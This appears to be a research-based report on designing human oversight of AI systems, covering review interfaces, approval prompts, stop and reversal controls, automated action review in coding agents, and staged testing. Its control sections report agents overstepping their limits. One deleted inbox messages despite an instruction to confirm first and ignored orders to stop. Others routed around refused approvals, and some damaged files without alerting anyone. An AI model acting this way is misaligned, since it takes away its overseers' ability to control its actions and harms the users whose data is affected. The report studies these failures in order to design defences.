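| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | A button to change a grade but none to accept one |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to check; choice of how to check | Ways to sort and group the answers |
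| Relational | Contact with other overseers, with the people affected, and with the AI | A board for sharing odd or funny answers with other tutors |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to re-evaluate an answer instead of regrading it by hand |

Participants noticed that they went back to grading every answer when each one had an "accept" button beside it, so two groups left the button out and let the overseer declare the whole task finished. This design suits jobs where checking a sample is enough. It would be a mistake for head scans, because a radiologist has to judge each one and the hospital needs to know that someone did.

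Other considerations can conflict with good oversight. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group drew it as a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make overseers more biased in its favour. They offer the twelve considerations as points to think about because improving one can worsen another.

The study gives good evidence that experts can mistake oversight for their old job, at least during their first 20 minutes. However, nobody has yet tested the paper designs, and the study did not measure how many grading errors participants caught, so we do not yet know whether a more satisfying interface also leads to better oversight.

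### Seventeen developers and their coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents have had more practice. These agents plan changes to a program, edit the files and run tests largely on their own. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

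Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The other five participants described similar experiences, but most of the 17 worked at firms with generous AI budgets, where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered.

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and they sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

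Some developers set limits beforehand by maintaining a file of standing instructions for the agent or a list of things it must never delete. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control whatever they did.

Developers drafted a plan with the agent, questioned it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code and left the agent to complete the rest. It was hard to know how much to spell out, because an agent may not infer requirements that a colleague would find obvious.

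Participants rarely watched the agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through a task often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Participants talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line that other systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and there was so much of it. Asking the agent for one fix could also change other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again.

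Developers relied on four shortcuts to get through the reviews. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

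Each shortcut replaces something hard to check with something easier, and each can fail. Suppose an agent writes code for refunds and the tests cover only full refunds. The tests can all pass even if the code pays out the wrong amount on partial refunds. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have left partial refunds out of both the code and the tests because of the same misunderstanding. One participant recognised this and argued that people could stop reading the code only if they took full responsibility for the tests.

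Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check completely. That seems right, and it suggests that designers should make the shortcuts safer instead of telling people to read more. One of the paper's proposals is to show the intention behind each change next to the code. An interface could also mark where the agent departed from its plan, which tests it wrote or altered, and what has changed since the last review. A team would have to test all of these proposals.

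The finding about watching agents live may not apply to longer tasks. Participants gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, so they could easily wait for the result. Reviewing afterwards also doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a customer's data.

### Making people think before they accept

Such shortcuts lead to automation bias. Designers have tried to interrupt them with cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think about a case before they can move on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" serves the same purpose.

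*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features make people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. The study analysed results from 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, about three quarters of which were right. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's stated confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

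The table shows how well people did at the first step, picking the ingredient to replace.

| What people worked with | Correct on all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But they did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, which suggests that the wrong suggestions still influenced them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

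The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a developer can't use the experiment to choose between asking for the person's judgment first and imposing a pause. In practice, the designs take quite different amounts of time. In the invented hospital with 240 scans a day, a 30-second pause would add two hours of waiting unless radiologists used it to read the image. Asking for their own finding first would add only a few clicks, because they have to read the scan anyway. But a hiring manager who relies on scores to avoid watching 50 hours of video would lose most of the time saved if asked to judge each candidate first.

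Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs, but this difference could be due to chance. Liking the system was associated with doing worse when it was wrong, so a team that lets overseers vote on the interface could end up with the one that helps them least in catching the system's errors.

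Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest viewing forcing as a change in how much effort a decision takes, because it makes effort unavoidable. In their own maze experiments, they made checking easier instead. Where developers can do that, it is probably the better choice, because it saves time and gives people less reason to avoid checking.

Later experiments on forcing are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on AI-written plans, which the interviewed developers had relied on heavily. 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, consider what would happen if a key step changed, do both, or just click "Proceed".

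People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered a changed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. The abstract's statement that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants thought the question about a changed step was more helpful.

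*AI Watchdog* (2026) studied whether people can resist a chatbot that tries to manipulate them, a task close to oversight. In an experiment with 150 people, a chatbot steered them towards particular choices, such as an overpriced hotel with a lower rating. When a second AI monitoring the conversation warned people at the moment of manipulation, the share who followed the chatbot's recommendation fell from 71.7% to 53.7%. Also requiring them to write a response to the warning brought no detectable further benefit, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

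*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the popular idea of using "reasoning probes" for high-stakes approvals, meaning questions such as what evidence would change the overseer's mind. The two measures above, making people answer questions about a plan and making them write a response to a warning, are similar, and neither clearly helped. Developers have better grounds for collecting the overseer's own judgment before showing the output. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this and point out that it leaves a record for later audits.

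### Showing uncertainty and ranking alerts

People need almost no time to read how confident the system is, and participants in the grading workshops asked for this information. Several studies mentioned earlier found that showing it made people less likely to rely on bad advice, but in the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Before designing a display around confidence, a team should use past cases to check that the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

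Ranking uses such signals to decide what overseers look at first. Suppose eight of the AI's grades for the graders' 82 answers are wrong, and a careful check takes a minute and always finds the error. In 20 minutes, a grader who picks answers at random will find about two of the eight. If the interface ranks the answers and five of the wrong grades are among the top 20, a grader who starts at the top will find those five in the same time.

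The other three, like the bleed that the detector gave a 1% probability, are now in a part of the list that nobody reads. One remedy is to reserve some checks, perhaps five of the 20, for answers chosen at random from the rest. The team would probably find slightly fewer errors today, but over time it would learn whether the ranking is missing a particular kind of error.

The order should also depend on how much harm an error would do. A one-point mistake matters more to a student at the pass mark than to one with top marks, even if the AI is equally unsure about both. Several workshop groups proposed sorting answers in ways like these but did not test whether it helped.

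Ranking can also undermine the practice of asking for the person's judgment first. A radiologist who sees that a scan has been moved up the queue can guess that the program flagged it. To keep the first judgment independent, the hospital could move some unflagged scans up too, though flagged ones would then wait a little longer.

Alerts often perform worse in use than in development. The software that detected manipulation in *AI Watchdog* agreed with the script on 92% of the conversation turns used to select it, but on about 80% during the experiment. An overseer who gets many false alerts will probably start to dismiss them, so the team should also measure the accuracy of alerts after release.

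### Arranging the job

Better interfaces cannot fix every cause of poor oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve an AI agent's work all day get tired and lose practice in doing the work themselves, which makes them less able to oversee it. They also describe a possible vicious circle. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

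The general argument fits what Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, but some of the evidence is thin. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews with 17 developers as evidence that the ability to oversee declines. (Passi co-wrote both papers.) The interviews show that developers take shortcuts. But nobody had measured how the same people reviewed code before they used agents, so the interviews can't show a decline, and the vicious circle is still a hypothesis.

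Mitchell and colleagues recommend many measures for organisations as well as developers but do not test any of them in their paper. Other research supports some of the measures better than others.

**Workload limits and breaks** have the strongest evidence behind them. It comes from the vigilance experiments, though most of those used tasks far duller than reading scans. An organisation can calculate a case limit from the time a proper check takes. In the invented hospital, an hour of breaks would lower a radiologist's limit from 120 scans a shift to 105. A manager who schedules 150 is accepting that some checks will be superficial.

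**Rotation** would move people between overseeing and other work, or between doing a task with AI and without it. This could relieve boredom and maintain skills, but on days without the program, the hospital would miss any extra bleeds the program would have found. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposal for rotation on research into fatigue and lost skills. That research makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how often people should rotate.

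**Training on known errors** lets overseers practise on cases where the system was wrong and then see the right answer. The mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests why this might matter. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

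A sales demonstration that includes only successes could build the same trust, but every reader in the experiment saw the correct suggestions first, so it can't show how much seeing errors early would have helped. *AI Watchdog* tested a form of advance training by telling some participants about manipulative tactics before the conversation. They followed the chatbot somewhat less often than people who received no help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training on errors is worth trying, but a hospital shouldn't count on it until it has evidence that its own radiologists catch more errors afterward.

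The AI Act already requires deployers to give overseers **authority**. Formal authority may not be enough, since the graders were free to change any grade and still didn't know which changes were their job. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers should not benefit when the output is approved. For example, a recruiter who earns a commission on each hire should not check a hiring program's scores. This proposal needs less evidence than the others, since organisations separate such roles in accounting for the same reason.

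**Incentives** have some support from the maze experiments, in which higher pay for correct answers helped. Few employers can pay for correct decisions, because they often learn too late, or never, which decisions were correct, but they can at least stop punishing overrides. If an override requires a five-minute form and an approval takes one click, a radiologist who rejects 20 false flags in a shift spends 100 minutes on forms. A target for cases per hour would then penalise the radiologist for careful work.

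Setting a target for overrides would be no better, since people could meet it by rejecting correct outputs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could also misuse data on how long people spend on each review, which overseers may see as surveillance. It would be fairer to make approving and overriding take equal effort, for instance by asking for a one-line reason on a random tenth of both. Managers could then judge overseers on whether a colleague reviewing the same cases makes the same decisions.

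## Controls for approving, overriding, reversing and stopping

An overseer who recognises a mistake needs a working control to act on it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. An agent can fail to follow an instruction, so the software around it has to enforce the control.

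Overseers need five controls: approving an action before it happens, disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing an action, and bringing the system to a safe state. The draft European standard has headings for all of these except approval. Approval matters most for agents, because they act by themselves unless something makes them wait.

### What each control needs

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. The software needs a list of actions that require permission, a block that the agent cannot remove, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The overseer should see the exact action, what it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. If the recipient or amount changes after approval, the software must require approval again. A gate fails when the overseer approves without checking, or when the request leaves out the fact that makes the action harmful.

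Disregarding an output means carrying on as if the system had not produced it, as a radiologist does with a flag they judge to be wrong. This works only if nothing else has used the output. A hiring manager can ignore a score, but if the software sorts applicants by score and the manager reads only the first 30, the score determines which applications get read. The software should therefore offer a view without the output, such as applicants in order of arrival. It should also log which outputs the overseer disregarded.

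An override replaces the AI's output with the person's own decision. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2025) gives the example of a warehouse AI that reorders goods, where a person must be able to change the quantity or timing before the order goes ahead. The software has to give that person permission to make the change, pass the new figure to every system that received the old one, and log both figures with the reason. It should also confirm that the change took effect. If the AI recalculates overnight and restores its own figure, the override has failed, and the person may not find out until the delivery arrives.

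Reversing undoes something the system has already done. It requires a stored copy of the earlier state and a log of what changed, both kept where the system cannot delete them. Before undoing anything, the overseer should see what else would change, since restoring yesterday's copy of a customer database would also erase today's orders. Some effects cannot be undone. A leaked password cannot be made secret again, and an applicant who was wrongly rejected may have taken another job before the decision is reversed.

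Stopping a system can be hard because it may be halfway through a task. Suppose an overseer halts a payroll agent after it has paid 200 of 500 employees. If the log is incomplete, whoever restarts the agent may pay some people twice. Developers could define a safe state in advance, in which the agent has finished the current payment, started no others, lost its access to the bank and left a list of everyone still unpaid. The overseer needs to see that the agent has stopped and know who will finish the work. A stop button that closes the window while payments continue in the background may be worse than no button, because the overseer stops monitoring the agent.

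### Intervening without switching the system off

Switching a system off also removes its benefits. Herrmann gives the example of the emergency brake assistant in lorries. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a lorry, the assistant can brake needlessly, so some drivers turn it off and occasionally forget to turn it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it is active again.

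Herrmann calls this kind of exceptional, temporary change an intervention. A system has *intervenability* if its interface provides the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention requires. The time limit also distinguishes intervening from reconfiguring. Someone who turns the knob on an office coffee machine to get one stronger cup has intervened if the next person still gets the usual coffee, but has reconfigured the machine for everybody if the setting stays changed. The system has to record interventions because a repeated one, such as drivers pressing the button at every motorway entrance, means that the assistant needs reconfiguring.

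Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they demand.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects an output for now | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes a single decision | Drives manually through a construction site |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current case | Lowers the car's speed on a scenic road |
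| 4 | Makes a change to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to find out whether the warning was needed |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a future period | Reduces the watering of a garden for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays several appliances in a smart home until the sun is out |

The interface for these controls must make clear when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control during it. People must be able to start and end an intervention quickly and undo its effects. Herrmann adds that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation backs them, which interface controls cannot ensure.

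The levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, and Herrmann did not test them. Herrmann knows of no complete intervention interface, only individual features such as the party mode on a heating system. Experiments are also hard to run because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers cannot easily reproduce.

Automatic resumption suits the brake assistant, which works well on most of the road and is dangerous to leave off. It would be a bad choice for the agent that was deleting the researcher's messages, because a timer would restart it before anyone knew what had gone wrong. A team should probably offer a temporary pause for a system that works properly but is in an unusual situation, and require a person to restart one that may be malfunctioning.

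### Reversibility as the test for approval

An agent that asked permission for every action would be nearly useless, so developers have to choose which actions need approval. The usual test is whether an action can be reversed. If people can easily undo it and will notice a mistake in time, the agent can go ahead and they can review the result. If it would be hard or impossible to undo, a person should approve it first.

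Suppose, for example, that 2% of an agent's actions are mistakes. Approving 1,000 file edits at 20 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours. Allowing them all and undoing the 20 bad ones at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, provided that somebody notices them. Now suppose the action is deleting a database that would take 200 hours to rebuild. The expected loss per deletion is 2% of 200 hours, or four hours. Even if a five-minute check caught only one mistake in ten, it would save an average of 24 minutes of rebuilding per deletion.

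Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can inspect and undo its changes. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

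These results are encouraging for files on one computer. The file system cannot recall an email or restore a database on someone else's server. It also leaves the user with a final review, and the tests don't show how well tired users would do it.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on preparation as well as on the type of action. Deleting a file is easy to undo if a backup exists and somebody has checked that it works. Developers can therefore make some dangerous actions safer, for instance by having "delete" move data to a locked archive for 30 days.

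### One coding agent, three actions

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to retire an old booking system and send the client a summary of how much people used it. The agent edits a settings file, deletes a database and sends an email.

| | Edit a settings file | Delete a database | Send an email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, from the stored version | Only with a working backup | No, once it has left |
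| When does a person decide? | After the edit, before it goes live | Before the deletion | Before sending |
| What must the software provide? | A separate working copy and the earlier version | A lock on deletion, a tested backup and a 30-day archive | An outbox that holds the message |
| What does the overseer see? | The lines removed and added | The database's name, number of records, last use and last successful test of the backup | The recipient, the text, the attachment and the data behind it |
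| How can the control fail? | The overseer skims a long list of changes | The backup is incomplete | The attachment contains data the client should not have |

The developer overseeing this can use all five controls. The agent reports that nobody uses the database any more. The developer disregards this, checks the access log and finds that the accounts department opened the database last week. The developer refuses the deletion until accounts has copied what it needs, overrides a misleading sentence in the email by rewriting it, and restores one line of the settings file. If the agent then starts changing files in another project, the developer stops it. In the safe state, the agent starts nothing new, the database stays as it was, the email remains in the outbox, and a list shows which edits are not yet live.

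The email is the hardest of the three to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps earlier, the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file it now wants to attach. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is where the file's contents came from, which the request doesn't show. The overseer needs to see that history next to the original restriction.

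A team can't judge reversibility one action at a time, because a later action can make an earlier one impossible to undo. For example, copying rows into a file is a harmless edit that anyone can undo, until an agent emails the file.

### Evidence on approval prompts

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which AI agents damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, 40% of those with a known outcome were unrecoverable. In 68% of those where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so overseers can't rely on the agent to alert them when they need to use "undo".

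Failures of user review were a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. At least six reports involved both problems. Most reports involved several causes, and failures of the agent's surrounding software (218) and of the model (168) were more common than failures of user review.

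The 80 reports are evidence that people stop using approval prompts, which is a different problem from reading them carelessly. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Public reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents an accident.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save.

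The practitioners' limits roughly follow whether an action can be reversed. Of those surveyed, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files and 23.4% would never allow it. Full administrator rights were something 56.1% would never grant, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Interviewees also considered whether a request fitted the task. Participants volunteered and described their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

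Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. They also note that "deny" is ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A prompt could offer both "not this action" and "not this approach at all" as answers. Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or haste.

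Better prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's stated limits. Each row of the table covers 20 of the volunteers.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
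| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final step, from the log to the consequence statement, cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Reviewers took at least twice as long with either of the fuller displays as with the short description, and found them much more demanding. At 33 seconds a decision, an agent that asks for permission 100 times a day would take up nearly an hour of its user's time, so developers can use such prompts only for a small number of actions.

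Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce that number. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

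The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave less protection. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more, but it suggests that rules set mostly to "ask" are a poor safeguard.

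### How agent products have responded

The makers of the main coding agents have moved routine approvals from people to software. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current project. It needs approval to go beyond these limits.

Since April 2026, users have been able to hand those approval requests to a second AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so a person had to answer three requests instead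 of 720.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, when the reviewer refuses an action, the software tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by other means, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. This partly addresses the ambiguity of "deny". Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, halt the current turn. A user can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again.

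Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that sorts the coding agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run freely. Edits inside the project do too, because users can review them through version control. A classifier model allows or blocks everything else, including shell commands and actions outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code passes the decision to a person.

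In Anthropic's tests, the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as consent. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned approval off, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

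Few people seem to review approval prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision, announced in August, to make auto mode standard on most plans. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

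The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data may do better. People also did much better in Yan's experiment, where those who approved every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than automated review did. But seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's set-up in this respect, and judging by the vigilance research, people would probably be poor at detecting dangerous commands there.

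Automated review therefore probably prevents more harm than a long series of prompts, but it is not human oversight, because no person judges the action. If the classifier consistently misclassifies one kind of request, it will make the same mistake for every user, and nobody will be watching at the time. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox and does not guarantee security. Teams that use such a reviewer need people to check a sample of its approvals afterwards.

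People may be more useful when they answer fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, but the gap suggests that people do engage with them. Many agents ask for nothing until the work is finished, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) identifies this as the dominant pattern. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, where they could catch an early error before the agent built on it.

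For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. Its own experiment shows that this review can add little if it is just one more prompt. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review before a database deletion is likely to add more if such requests are rare and include details the reviewer can check, such as the number of records and the date of the last working backup.

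## Testing and revising oversight in each development cycle

Software teams usually build a version of a system, test it, revise it and test it again, much as ISO 9241-210 recommends for interfaces. Human oversight also needs repeated testing. A design that passes a test can fail months later, even if the interface has not changed, because the model may make different mistakes and the overseers may check its output less carefully.

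### Why a passed test goes out of date

A newer model usually gets more answers right than its predecessor, but it can also get some wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

An updated model can fail at tasks the older version handled correctly. For example, the small model Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each of five updates failed 10 to 17 of those.

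Those were small open models from 2023 to 2025, but newer commercial models show the same pattern. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade the relevance of search results, changing only the model version. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

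An update that makes a system more accurate can still weaken oversight, because people learn where a system tends to be wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients. Per thousand patients, the program's errors drop from 50 to 20. If the doctor used to catch 40 of the 50 and now catches none of the 20, the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 20.

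Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the people who rely on it, using a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects with an AI's help. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and doing the work without the AI earned nothing. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, accepting everything also earned nothing on average, so people could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. People did worse than with no update if it introduced new kinds of error, and better if it only removed errors. Players saw the result of every decision, which overseers in real jobs often don't, so those overseers might take longer to adjust.

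Developers who train their own model can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often make an update more compatible with the old version with little loss of accuracy, although full compatibility led to a larger loss. A company that buys its model usually can't do this.

Overseers' habits can change even when the model stays the same. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an Anthropic study of people using its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had partly replaced advance approval with stepping in later. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development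 but barely exist anywhere else* points out that growing trust may not be the only cause, because experienced users also set more ambitious tasks and the product kept improving.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study of people who discussed doubtful claims with an AI. They questioned it more in the early weeks, but by the fourth week passive agreement had risen from 23.0% to 28.5%. A one-hour test with new users measures how people check a system before such habits form.

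### A sequence of tests

Medical researchers have worked out staged testing in some detail. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four phases, from testing components to monitored clinical use. Moving to the next phase requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge, and a way to go back.

The sequence below applies this idea to the program that scores recorded job interviews. Suppose the team requires hiring managers to catch at least 80% of wrong scores and reject at most 10% of correct ones. These figures and those in the table are invented.

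| Step | Start when | Test | Stop and revise if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper or simulated prototype | The team has written its risk scenarios and pass marks | Five hiring managers work through ten past interviews with a mock-up | Anyone cannot find the warning about poor audio or the way to override a score |
| Trial with seeded errors | All five managers can find both | Twenty managers judge 40 scores each, eight of them wrong, at the pace of real work | They miss either pass mark |
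| Silent running | The managers pass, and the team freezes the model version | The program scores real applicants for four weeks, but nobody involved in hiring sees the scores | Scores arrive too late to use, or errors appear that the trial did not include |
| Limited pilot | The team has fixed these problems, and a named person can halt the program | One department uses the scores for three months, and a second recruiter rechecks a random sample | Managers fall below a pass mark, or an override fails to take effect |
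| Wider release | The pilot passes at full workload | Departments join one at a time, with the same rechecks | Any department falls below a pass mark |
| Retest after a change | The model, interface or staffing changes | The team repeats the earliest step that the change could affect | The changed system fails, in which case the old version stays in use |

Silent running, often called a silent trial or shadow mode, is common in medicine. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no formal guidelines for running these trials and wide variation in what they measured.

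A silent trial also can't test the overseers, because they don't see the output. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly notes that silent running can reveal delays, missing data and poor performance, but that the effects of people acting on the output need a separate comparison. A silent trial is probably most useful for oversight because it collects real errors. If it shows that the interview program misjudges applicants who pause for a long time, the team should add such cases to the seeded-error trial and repeat it before starting the pilot.

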